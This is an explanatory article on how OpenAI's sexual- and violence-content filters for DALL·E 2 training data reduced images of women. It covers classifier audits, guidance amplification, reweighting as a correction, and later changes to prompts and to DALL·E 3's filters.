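# OpenAI's DALL·E 2 pretraining filters and their effect on gender bias

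## How OpenAI filtered the training images, and what happened to images of women

DALL·E 2 turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI began previewing it to a limited number of people in April 2022 and, according to the company's product page *DALL·E 2*, opened a beta version in July. In June, OpenAI published *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a blog post by the researcher Alex Nichol on the changes the company had made to the training data. DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and OpenAI had removed sexual and violent images before training. The filtering did roughly what OpenAI wanted, but it had an unexpected side effect. A model trained on the remaining images sometimes produced fewer pictures of women than a model trained on all of them.

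The side effect follows from how image generators learn. DALL·E 2 and its predecessor GLIDE, which OpenAI presented in December 2021, both rely on diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image and the model learns to predict it. Afterwards the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Each training image normally counts equally, so the model does best when it produces things about as often as they appear in the training data. If a tenth of the pictures captioned "a beach" show a sunset, roughly a tenth of the generated beaches should show one too. Removing images from the data therefore also changes the proportions of the output, including proportions unrelated to the reason for the removal.

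Dataset bias is an imbalance present in the images before any filtering, for instance if most web pictures of chief executives show men. Filter-induced bias is the additional imbalance that arises when a filter removes more of one group than of another. OpenAI addressed only filter-induced bias, calling the repair of dataset bias a difficult sociotechnical task. Its goal was for a model trained on the filtered data to be no more biased than one trained on the unfiltered data.

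### Building the filter

A training-image filter combines a classifier with a threshold. The classifier scores each image for how likely it is to be sexual or violent, and the developer removes every image that scores above the threshold. Recall is the share of sexual or violent images that the filter catches, and a false positive is a harmless image that it removes. With a given classifier, the developer can raise recall only by lowering the threshold, which also produces more false positives.

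OpenAI reused a method from its work on GLIDE. It first wrote a specification of the two categories, graphic violence and sexual content, so that the people labelling images would follow the same standard. It then gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category and trained its classifiers on them.

A few hundred examples is a small sample for a classifier that has to filter hundreds of millions of images, most of them unlike any in the sample. Labelling more images at random would not have helped much, since most would have been easy cases. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which people label the images most likely to improve the classifier, the developer retrains it, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI ran two of these loops, each aimed at a different kind of error.

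One loop was meant to reduce false positives. OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly every sexual or violent image it could recognise, along with many harmless ones. Human labellers then checked the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labellers' corrections taught the classifier which kinds of pictures it was wrongly flagging, and the labellers were spared some exposure to disturbing material. Because they checked only flagged images, they could not find the ones that the classifier had missed.

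To find those misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on its labelled images, each time holding back a different part of the set and testing the new version on that part. The classifiers repeatedly labelled some sexual or violent images as harmless, which suggested that they would miss similar images elsewhere. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled collection for the nearest neighbours of these images, meaning the pictures closest to them in a numerical representation of visual appearance, and had people label the results. The search and retraining took minutes because they ran on many graphics processors, and might otherwise have taken hours or days.

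The second loop only finds more examples of blind spots already represented in the labelled set, so a type of violent image unlike any labelled example could escape both loops. OpenAI published no measured recall for the finished filters, so their miss rate is unknown outside the company.

### The choice of threshold and its price

For the final pass over the whole dataset, OpenAI set the thresholds to favour recall, so the filters caught more of the unwanted images but also removed more acceptable ones. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can later teach a model what it lacks by fine-tuning it (training it further on additional data), but that making a model forget something it has already learned is much harder.

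The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. Even an accurate filter can produce this result, because harmless images vastly outnumber the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1% of all images were sexual or violent, and a filter caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, it would remove about 5% of the data, and four out of five removed images would be harmless.

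OpenAI's reasoning about the threshold is sound if developers notice which data is missing, since only then can they add it later. A filter tuned for recall produces many false positives, and these may affect some subjects more than others. If they were spread evenly, the dataset would be slightly smaller but otherwise little changed.

OpenAI had earlier taken a much blunter approach. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) presented a large generator, which the company did not release, and a small one with 300 million parameters, which it released publicly as GLIDE (filtered). They removed all images of people from the public model's training data, along with violent images and some hate symbols. They tuned the people filter to miss fewer than 1% of images of people, and found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024 images. They later tested the released model with adversarial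 prompts, and it produced no recognisable humans.

The generator that Nichol and colleagues studied could not draw people, so it could not draw too few women, although they did find other stereotypes in it. It produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". But few customers would want a general image generator that cannot draw people. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI kept people in the training data and tried to remove only sexual and violent images. The filter therefore had to sort pictures of people into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and if its error rates differed between women and men, it could bias the model.

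### The comparison of two GLIDE models

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on all the data and one on the data that remained after filtering. Differences between the two models should therefore come from the filtering, apart from some chance variation between training runs. The filtered model in this comparison is not the public GLIDE (filtered), whose training data contained no people.

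The filters worked as intended in that the filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when OpenAI asked for it. For example, it almost never produced guns for the prompt "military protest", according to an OpenAI figure caption that *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (2022) reproduces.

For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model tended to produce more men than women, which OpenAI attributed mostly to bias in the training data. As a side effect of the filtering, the filtered model produced almost exclusively men for the same prompt. The prompt is neither sexual nor violent, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that a filter against pornography affected the result.

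This finding is about GLIDE, not DALL·E 2. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, modified GLIDE's architecture to build the part of DALL·E 2 that draws images. They added a model that first turns the caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture should contain, and the modified GLIDE model then draws an image from it. They reported that the result matched GLIDE in quality and produced more varied images. Both systems learn the proportions of their data, so filter-induced bias should appear in both, but DALL·E 2's greater variety is a reason not to assume the bias was equally severe there.

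### Counting words in the captions

A few generated images of executives are weak evidence, so OpenAI also used the captions to measure the filters' effect on the training data. Because the filters processed only the images, changes in the captions' wording would indirectly show which kinds of images had been removed. OpenAI hand-picked a few keywords, including "parent", "woman" and "kid", and computed how often each appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The count took a few minutes on the company's computing cluster.

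The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. They removed 5% of all images, which suggests that they removed pictures of people at a higher rate than images overall, especially pictures of women.

How large is that shift? Take a dataset in which "woman" and "man" appear equally often, 100 times each. After filtering, 86 and 94 remain. Of the 180 that are left, women make up 47.8% and men 52.2%. (OpenAI speaks of relative frequencies, which could mean either raw counts or shares of all captions. The split comes out the same both ways, since any common factor cancels.)

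The filters turned an even split into one a little over two percentage points off centre. In a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, that shift is far too large to be chance, but it is much too small to explain the "a ceo" result by itself. A model that simply reproduced these proportions would generate slightly fewer women as executives, and a viewer looking at a page of samples would probably not notice. OpenAI treated the word count as large-scale confirmation of what it had seen in the samples. The count does confirm the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect in the samples needs a further explanation.

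Part of the answer may be that the count, which OpenAI itself called a proxy, is an average over every caption that contains the word. The filters may have removed images of women in portraits or offices at a very different rate from images of women in general, and the caption of a photograph of a chief executive may well contain neither "woman" nor "man".

### Guidance as a possible amplifier

Guidance, a sampling technique that pushes a generated image towards what is most typical of the prompt, may also have contributed to the "a ceo" result. OpenAI's June post does not discuss guidance, and the company reported no test of its effect on that result. The explanation below is therefore a hypothesis, though OpenAI's earlier work provides some support for it.

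Nichol and colleagues prepared GLIDE for guidance by replacing a fifth of the captions with empty text late in training, so the model learned to predict noise both with and without a caption. During sampling, it makes both predictions at every step. The difference between them represents the caption's contribution, which the sampler multiplies by a number called the guidance scale. A scale of 1 leaves the contribution unchanged, and a scale of 3, which Nichol and colleagues used in their main human evaluation, triples it. The evaluators found guided pictures more realistic and closer to the caption than unguided ones, but guidance also makes the pictures less varied.

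Reducing the variety of images can make them more stereotyped. Nichol and colleagues observed that guidance amplified the biases of GLIDE (filtered). For example, when asked for "a religious place", the model tended to produce church-like buildings, and this tendency was stronger with guidance at 3 than without guidance. They could not have tested whether guidance has the same effect on the gender of executives with that model, because it did not generate images of people.

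The idealised mathematics shows how strong such an effect could be. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, a 2026 paper with that title, gives the distribution that guidance implicitly aims at. Write p(x|c) for the probability of an image x given the caption c, p(x) for its probability without any caption, and γ for the guidance scale. The target is then proportional to

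p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ)

Now simplify drastically and suppose that there are only two kinds of picture, those of women and those of men. The odds of a woman, meaning her probability divided by that of a man, then follow the same rule:

guided odds = (odds for the prompt)^γ × (odds in all images)^(1−γ)

If women make up half of all images, their overall odds are 1 and the second factor drops out, so guidance just raises the odds for the prompt to a power. If women appear in 30% of the pictures that match a prompt, the odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. At a scale of 3, they become 0.43 cubed, or about 0.08, and the share of women in the output falls to about 7%. If women appear in only 25% of the matching pictures, their share of the output falls below 4%. A drop of five points in the data therefore reduces women from one in fourteen output pictures to one in twenty-eight, though a viewer could fairly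 describe either output as almost exclusively men.

However, if the filter reduces images of women by the same factor everywhere, the loss appears in both the prompt's odds and the overall odds, and most of the amplification cancels. The table adds this case, using the caption counts. All the starting shares are invented.

| Case | Women among images for the prompt | Women among all images | Women in the output at scale 3 |
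|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30% | 50% | 7.3% |
| Filter hits women harder in images for this prompt | 25% | 50% | 3.6% |
| Filter thins out women equally everywhere | 28.2% | 47.8% | 6.7% |

Guidance can thus magnify a filter's effect only where the filter removed women from the pictures behind a particular prompt at a higher rate than elsewhere. The required difference may be large. Women still appeared in a noticeable minority of the images that OpenAI's unfiltered model produced for "a ceo". If that minority was 30% after guidance at a scale of 3, the underlying share in this simplified world was about 43%. To reduce the share in the output to 5%, the filter would have to lower the underlying share to about 27%. If it removed 6% of the men, it would have to remove more than half of the women, which seems high for pictures of business leaders. Guidance probably helps to explain why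 a modest skew in the data became so stark in the generated images, but on these numbers it does not explain the whole effect.

The formula is an approximation. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guidance does not sample from the distribution it supposedly targets. In the simple cases they analysed, stronger guidance drew more samples from the edge of the range of images that fit the condition. The percentages above show that amplification is possible and what it depends on, but they don't estimate what happened inside GLIDE.

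### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI did not publish the data that would settle much of this. It did not report how many images it generated for "a ceo", how many of them showed women, or how many other prompts it tried. The number of images matters because "almost exclusively" could be partly luck with sixteen samples from each model, but not with a thousand. OpenAI also did not report the guidance scale. It named a few of its keywords but not the full list, and gave the size of the change for only two of them, "woman" and "man".

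The effect was already public by June. OpenAI had issued a risk document, *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations*, during the spring preview. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), published when only about 400 people had access to the system, drew on that document. It reported that OpenAI's researchers had wanted to remove sexual content because it could harm women disproportionately, and had then found that the system generated fewer images of women in general. Vox called this erasure, a second kind of harm to women. The June post added the comparison of the two GLIDE models, the caption counts, and a correction that gives some of the remaining images more weight in training.

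Pictures from the public version of DALL·E 2 cannot replace the missing counts. OpenAI later changed how the system handled prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", so that the results would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI reported in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Because OpenAI applied this technique at the system level, on top of whatever the model had learned, the gender balance of the finished pictures no longer showed how the filter had affected the training data.

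## Why the filter removed more images of women than of men

OpenAI offered two possible explanations for the imbalance. First, even if women and men appear online about equally often, women may appear more often in sexual contexts, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. Second, the classifier may wrongly flag harmless images of women more often than harmless images of men. OpenAI thought this bias could come from the implementation or from how it had defined the filtered category, despite its efforts to prevent this while collecting and validating the data.

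The two explanations call for different remedies. A better classifier would reduce an imbalance caused by errors, but it would not help if the web really does contain more sexualised images of women than of men. In that case, any developer who removes sexual images will lose more images of women and will have to compensate in another way.

### Two routes to the same numbers

For any group of images, the share that a filter removes has two parts:

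removal rate = (share truly sexual × recall) + (share harmless × false positive rate)

Either explanation can produce the drops OpenAI found in how often its captions used "woman" (14%) and "man" (6%). The figures in the table are invented, and they assume perfect recall and exclude violent images.

| Case | Group | Truly sexual | False positive rate | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data differ | Women | 9.5% | 5% | 14% |
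| Only the data differ | Men | 1.1% | 5% | 6% |
| Only the errors differ | Women | 2% | 12.2% | 14% |
| Only the errors differ | Men | 2% | 4.1% | 6% |

In the top row, for instance, the filter removes the 9.5% of images that are sexual and 5% of the remaining 90.5%, which adds up to 14%.

The caption counts therefore cannot distinguish between the explanations, but the content of the removed images could. About two thirds of the removed images of women would be truly sexual if only the data differed between the sexes, compared with about one in seven if only the filter's errors differed. OpenAI could have had people label a random sample of the removed images of each sex, but it published no such count. It did say that most of the removed images were harmless, which means false positives were common. However, that statement also covers pictures without people, and common errors can still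 affect both sexes equally.

The filter could also have removed more images of women if it missed a larger share of the sexual images of men. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap of eight percentage points, because OpenAI had tuned the filter to miss very little. At least 8% of the images of each sex would have to be sexual, and at exactly 8% the filter would have to catch every sexual image of women and miss every one of men.

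The violence filter probably removed more images of men than of women. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Men appeared 57% more often than expected in images whose captions contained words related to crime. Such words are only a rough guide to violent pictures, but if the violence filter did remove more men, the sexual-content filter must have been more lopsided than the combined figures of 14% and 6% suggest.

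### Harmless photographs that classifiers flag

Several public classifiers make more mistakes on images of women. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers that flag images as "not safe for work" (NSFW). Their photographs came from two research collections, Microsoft's COCO and Google Conceptual Captions, which Google gathered automatically from the web. Human annotators had already recorded the perceived gender of the people shown. Leu and colleagues kept only images in which everyone had the same perceived gender and treated them all as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive.

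Two of the three classifiers build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in a shared numerical space. CLIP-classifier adds a small trained network to CLIP, and the organisation LAION provided this classifier alongside its LAION-5B dataset. CLIP-distance measures how close an image is to 17 undisclosed concepts and is the safety checker in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The third, NSFW-CNN, is a conventional image classifier that developers used to filter the RedCaps dataset. The table gives the false positive rates.

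| Classifier | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | COCO, women | COCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity. To see which parts of a picture mattered, Leu and colleagues masked random regions and observed how CLIP-classifier's score changed. The score depended mostly on faces, especially women's. In one photograph the woman's face had the most influence, even though the man beside her showed much more skin. The classifier flagged only one of 11,685 control pictures without people.

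The invented false positive rates of 12.2% and 4.1% are well within the range of real classifiers. CLIP-classifier had a much larger gap on the web photographs, while CLIP-distance had almost none on COCO. But OpenAI trained its own classifiers on its own labels, and nobody outside the company could audit them this way. Leu and colleagues also did not measure how many sexual images the classifiers missed, partly for lack of reliable test data and partly because of ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such images.

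The drop from 18.5% to 5.1% for the same classifier also shows that a false positive rate depends on the pictures as well as the model. Leu and colleagues suggested that the web photographs may include more images that resemble sexual ones. If the web has many harmless pictures of women in swimwear and few comparable pictures of men, a classifier will make more mistakes on women because it sees more borderline pictures of them. OpenAI's two explanations therefore overlap, since an imbalance in the data can also lead the classifier to make more errors on one gender.

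Comparing nudes with nudes removes some of this difference. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three other NSFW classifiers on 3,173 artworks tagged as female or male nudes, all of which they counted as safe. One classifier flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male nudes, another flagged 7.7% and 4.5%, and the third flagged 35.0% and 35.7%. These gaps are far smaller than the worst ones in the photograph audit, as one would expect if the type of picture matters. However, the classifiers were different, and most paintings are easy to tell from photographs.

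Developers still use filters of this kind. *MONET* (2026) describes a large open image dataset that excludes any image flagged by at least one of three detectors. One of these is the dating company Bumble's detector, which had the 7.7% and 4.5% rates on nude art. Under this rule, the dataset loses every image that any detector wrongly flags, so a bias in one detector carries over into the dataset.

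OpenAI also mentioned the category's definition as a possible source of bias. For The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), the journalist and AI entrepreneur Gianluca Mauro submitted photographs of himself to a Microsoft tool that scores how "racy" an image is. He scored below 22% bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when someone held the bra next to him. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men.

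A test on a single image of a man in a bra cannot establish an error rate, but it illustrates how much depends on what the labellers count as sexual. If a developer's instructions treat underwear or a bare chest as sexual on a woman but not on a man, a classifier that follows them perfectly will remove more images of women. Whether those removals are correct depends on whether one accepts the instructions, so the "share truly sexual" in the formula depends on them too. OpenAI's post does not reproduce the instructions its labellers used.

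Classifier errors are the more natural explanation for the prompt "a ceo". Few pictures of female executives are sexual, so a filter that correctly removed sexual images would remove few of them. A classifier that reacts to women's faces could wrongly remove ordinary business portraits. But even CLIP-classifier flagged fewer than a fifth of the women in the web photographs, whereas the guidance calculation above required more than half.

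### Sexualised images of women on the web

The evidence for the data explanation is striking but harder to interpret. For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched LAION-400M, which Girrbach and colleagues later labelled. Words even weakly connected to women, such as "aunty", "mummy" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), returned pornographic images.

The search software might have been partly responsible, so the researchers also examined the dataset directly. They collected all entries whose captions contained a given word, then checked each caption and web address for terms such as "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult". They found at least one such term in 34.1% of the entries for "Desi", which refers to people of South Asian origin, 28.2% of those for "Latina" and 16.4% of those for "nun".

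This method is crude, because a shop listing for an adult-size nun costume would count as a match. Birhane and colleagues also gave no figures for comparable words about men, such as "Latino" or "monk", so their counts show that sexual material surrounds some words for women, but not how much more of it there is than around words for men.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a later study of text filters, does compare the sexes. It matched names on web pages to a database of people drawn mainly from Wikidata, which records gender and occupation, and then applied five filters for harmful language, two based on word lists and three on classifiers. All five affected women most, though some gaps were tiny. The largest effect came from a word list whose most frequent matches were sexual terms. It removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western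 men.

Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation, although it was not among the five most common before filtering. For men, the most common occupations among the removed mentions were much the same as those overall. The occupations came from Wikidata, a separate database, so this result does not depend on a classifier's labels for sexual content. It supports the data explanation, at least for text about people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry.

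Running an NSFW classifier over a large sample of images and comparing the shares it flags for women and men would be a circular way to test whether the data sexualises women more. The flagged share is the left-hand side of the formula, which already mixes correct detections with false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags more images of women, the data will seem to sexualise women more even if it doesn't.

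Several studies measure sexualized content with classifiers that may rate images of women as more sexual than comparable images of men. *'Racy' women on Google image search*, by the German broadcaster DW, reported that Google's SafeSearch classifier rated over 40% of the image results for women from Brazil and the Dominican Republic as likely to be racy, against 4% for American women. SafeSearch is one of the tools that The Guardian found to rate women as more suggestive than men in comparable pictures. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares NSFW detection rates in AI-generated images and acknowledges that detectors may flag women more often.

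Human checks can correct a model's errors, but only in the images people inspect. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) used an NSFW model to score the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet image collection. Bikinis, swimsuits, miniskirts and bras, categories that mostly showed young women, had the highest average scores. They then inspected images by hand and confirmed 62 as misogynistic, including pornographic pictures and ones that voyeurs had taken on beaches. Because the model's scores helped guide their inspection, the search could easily have missed sexual images that the model scored low, including images of men.

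Even the overall amount of sexual material is uncertain. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that when four safety classifiers were run on the same 7.94 million training images, the strictest flagged 12.8% as unsafe and the most lenient flagged 1.2%. That gap is wider than the one between the hypothetical shares, 9.5% and 1.1%, at which the data alone would explain OpenAI's caption counts.

### Filters that select for quality

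Filters unrelated to sexual content can also skew the gender balance. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a common quality filter on CommonPool, the raw image collection of the research benchmark DataComp. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image and discards low-scoring pairs. Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%, as the benchmark's creators had done.

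To estimate the effect on women and men, they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 random images and kept the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The number of men per woman therefore rose by about 15%, compared with about 9% for OpenAI's filter based on the caption counts. A second labelling method, which compared the faces with a database of people who had reported their own gender, also gave a higher pass rate for men (28%) than for women (25%).

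Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, in which an underrepresented group loses a larger share of its images than a well-represented group, widening the original gap. The pattern also appeared within age groups. Among faces the software judged to be under 20, girls and young women outnumbered boys and young men, and their images passed the filter more often. Among older faces, men outnumbered women, and their images passed more often.

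Hong and colleagues did not show that CLIP rejected pictures because women were in them. Pictures of men might, for example, come more often from websites with accurate captions. The gender labels were also guesses made by a computer, and the DataComp team had applied an NSFW filter before the audit began. Hong and colleagues did not study that filter, which may have contributed to the initial shortage of women.

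Other quality filters remove a smaller share of material about women than about men. In the study by Stranisci and Hardmeier, a filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15.1% of the mentions of Western men and 12.7% of those of Western women. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines a model that developers used to select training images from LAION-5B by scoring how attractive each image was. At a strict threshold, the model was more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned women and more likely to remove those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. A filter without a sexual criterion can therefore still change the share of women, and may increase it.

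## How OpenAI corrected the imbalance, and what remained

OpenAI kept the filtered dataset and changed how much each remaining image counted in training. This method, called reweighting, multiplies an image's training loss (the error the model learns to reduce) by a weight chosen for that image. A weight of 2 has roughly the same effect as including the image twice.

OpenAI explained the idea with an invented dataset of 50 cat photos and 50 dog photos. A filter removes half of the cat photos and three quarters of the dog photos, so a model trained on the remaining photos would draw about two cats for every dog. Doubling the weight of every dog photo would correct this.

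That is easy when somebody already knows that dogs are missing, but a filter that runs over hundreds of millions of images may also thin out subjects nobody thought to check. OpenAI therefore wanted to compute the weights without choosing categories by hand, and it used an approach similar to the one in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2020).

### Computing the weights

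Choi and colleagues used a large, unbalanced dataset and a reference dataset with the desired balance, which could be much smaller. Neither had to be labeled for gender or any other attribute. They trained a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from, and used its probabilities to work out which kinds of image were overrepresented or underrepresented in the large dataset.

OpenAI used its own unfiltered data as the reference. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to predict which dataset each image came from. Every image that survived the filter is in both datasets, so nothing in such an image identifies which one it was drawn from. The classifier can only learn which kinds of image are more common in one dataset than in the other.

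Write u(x) for the frequency of a kind of image x in the unfiltered data and f(x) for its frequency in the filtered data. With equal samples from both, the correct probabilities are

P(unfiltered | x) = u(x) / (u(x) + f(x))

P(filtered | x) = f(x) / (u(x) + f(x))

An image's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the unfiltered data divided by the probability that it came from the filtered data, which equals u(x) / f(x). An image that is twice as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data gets a weight of 2. In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so the classifier should give a dog photo a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered data.

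| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 50 | 50 |
| Images after filtering | 25 | 12.5 |
| Probability of "unfiltered" | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Images after filtering × weight | 18.75 | 18.75 |

Dogs again count twice as much as cats, and the two groups contribute equally to training.

The correction needed between women and men was much smaller. Going by OpenAI's caption counts, filtering an evenly split dataset would leave 86 images of women for every 94 of men, so an image of a woman needs about 9% more weight than an image of a man. To make this correction, a classifier that gives images of men a probability of 0.50 must give images of women about 0.52. At 0.51, it would make less than half of the correction. This is why it matters to check on separate data that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, as Choi and colleagues recommended. OpenAI's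 post does not mention such a check.

Choi and colleagues tested their method on photographs of celebrities' faces. In one experiment, women made up 90% of the large dataset and half of the reference dataset. Reweighting reduced their measure of gender imbalance by an average of 49.3% compared with training on both datasets without weights. In a sample of 100 generated faces, an automatic classifier labeled 52 as women and 48 as men. Image quality was slightly lower.

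They trained their generator on both the reference dataset and the lopsided one. OpenAI could not do the same, because its reference dataset contained the images it wanted to keep away from the model.

### Why the classifier had to be weak

OpenAI wanted a classifier that was less than perfectly accurate, because one that learned exactly which images the filter removes would have been useless for reweighting.

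In the cats and dogs example, a perfect classifier would identify each of the 62.5 removed photos as certainly unfiltered. Their weights would be infinite but have no effect, because those photos are no longer in the training data. Each of the 37.5 surviving photos, cat or dog, would make up 1/100 of the unfiltered data and 1/37.5 of the filtered data, which gives a weight of 0.375. Because the surviving photos would all have the same weight, the proportions of cats and dogs in the filtered data would not change.

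A weaker classifier cannot distinguish the dog images the filter removed from those it kept. Its predictions reflect only that dog images have become rarer, so the remaining ones receive extra weight to make up for those missing. OpenAI got this behaviour by using a linear probe on a small CLIP model. The probe computes a single weighted sum of the numbers CLIP uses to represent an image. OpenAI wanted it to capture broad categories without confidently predicting whether the filter would remove any particular image.

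Reweighting the surviving images cannot restore kinds of image that the filter removed entirely. Choi and colleagues assumed that both datasets cover the same kinds of image, only in different proportions, and they left partly disjoint datasets to future work. A filter breaks that assumption by design. If it removes every photograph of women at the beach, reweighting only makes the model see the remaining women more often, perhaps in offices and kitchens. This restores the number of women but not the range of pictures. Choi and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own method, because it draws the additional members of a rare group from few examples.

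The probe may also be too coarse. Suppose the filter removed 14% of all images of women but 40% of portraits of female executives, and the probe detected only that women had become rarer. It would give every image of a woman a weight of about 1.16. Of every 100 portraits of female executives, the 60 that remained would then count as about 70, even though the count for women as a whole had recovered. Guidance would amplify the remaining gap because it is specific to executives. How well the probe avoids this depends on how well CLIP's numbers separate female executives from other women.

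Reweighting also carries a risk in the other direction, because the images with the highest weights are those that most resemble the removed ones. Many of them will be harmless, but they may include sexual images that the filter missed. In OpenAI's example, an image with a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a missed explicit image with that score would count four times. OpenAI did not report whether reweighting made the model's output more explicit.

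### What the correction achieved

OpenAI repeated its caption count, this time weighting each occurrence of a word by the weight of its image. For most of the words it checked, the frequencies moved closer to those in the unfiltered data. The reduction for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% reduction for "man" became a 1% increase.

The correction removed almost all of the measured imbalance, but it is unclear which new figure belongs to which word. The post lists the words as "man" and "woman" but gives their old values in the opposite order. If the new values follow the order of the old ones, "woman" ended 1% below its original frequency and "man" 1% above. In a dataset evenly split before filtering, women would then make up 49.5% of the two groups, compared with 47.8% before the correction. If the order is reversed, they would make up 50.5%.

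OpenAI found it reassuring that weights computed from images alone improved a measure based on text. The weights and the measure are less independent than that suggests, because CLIP learned to represent images by matching them with captions. The measure also averages over all images of women, so it could not reveal the problem with executives described above.

OpenAI also tested the correction more directly by fine-tuning the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. The model's output on the biased examples that OpenAI had already found became much more like the unfiltered model's. OpenAI did not report how many women and men appeared in the images. Because these examples had prompted the correction, results for prompts chosen afterwards would have been more informative.

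Even a perfect result would have left a skewed generator, since the unfiltered model already drew more men than women for "a ceo".

### Changing the prompts

In July 2022, OpenAI made a system-level change for prompts that don't specify race or gender. It aimed to make DALL·E 2's images reflect the diversity of the world's population rather than the makeup of the unfiltered data. Biased images that users had flagged during the preview helped OpenAI design and evaluate the change.

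The twelvefold rise in the share of users who called the pictures diverse is hard to interpret. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, at most about 8% could have said so before the change. The share could have risen from 8% to 96% or from 1% to 12%, and the figure does not separate gender from race.

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the correction worked. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) noted that many outsiders suspected that the system added words to users' prompts. If so, the added words could make women appear in images when the prompt didn't specify gender, but they could not improve the model's ability to draw women.

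That ability was uneven. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared DALL·E 2's pictures with photographs from an image search. The pictures generally resembled the photographs more closely when the prompt named the gender the model already favoured for the occupation. The model favoured men for "a portrait of an announcer". Adding "female" produced women, but they were less varied than the male announcers and mostly appeared to be of East Asian descent.

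### DALL·E 3's narrower filters

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes looser versions of the broad filters for sexual and violent images, alongside more specific filters for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI said this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Looser filters keep images that the earlier ones would have removed, so they can restore kinds of picture that reweighting cannot.

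OpenAI gave no figure for the reduction. It reported that DALL·E 3 by default generated a disproportionate number of people who looked white, female and young, and that DALL·E 2 had similar biases. The skew toward women is hard to reconcile with Naik and Nushi's finding that 70% of the people DALL·E 2 generated for the prompt "person" were men.

OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts before they reached DALL·E 3, to vary the people in the pictures. On an internal test of how well the rewriting followed OpenAI's guidelines, the original instructions to ChatGPT scored 60.8 and improved instructions scored 64.0. Adding a second language model that revised the prompts further raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed and complexity among its reasons.

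Early versions of DALL·E 3 also sometimes produced suggestive pictures that nobody had asked for, especially of women. Even a prompt describing a person having a picnic in a park could produce one. OpenAI trained a classifier to detect such pictures. When it flagged one, the system ran the prompt again and steered the new image away from whatever had triggered the flag. On a set of prompts designed to elicit these pictures, the rate at which they appeared fell to 0.7%.

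This safeguard may have reintroduced some of the gender bias at a later stage. To clean the classifier's training labels, OpenAI used a Microsoft service that scores how racy an image is. The Guardian had found that this kind of tool gave high scores to a man wearing a bra. OpenAI set its own cut-off after checking 1,024 images by hand, because it did not trust the service's yes-or-no results. On one test set, the finished classifier wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless images, down from 22% for an early version. OpenAI did not report separate rates for women and men.

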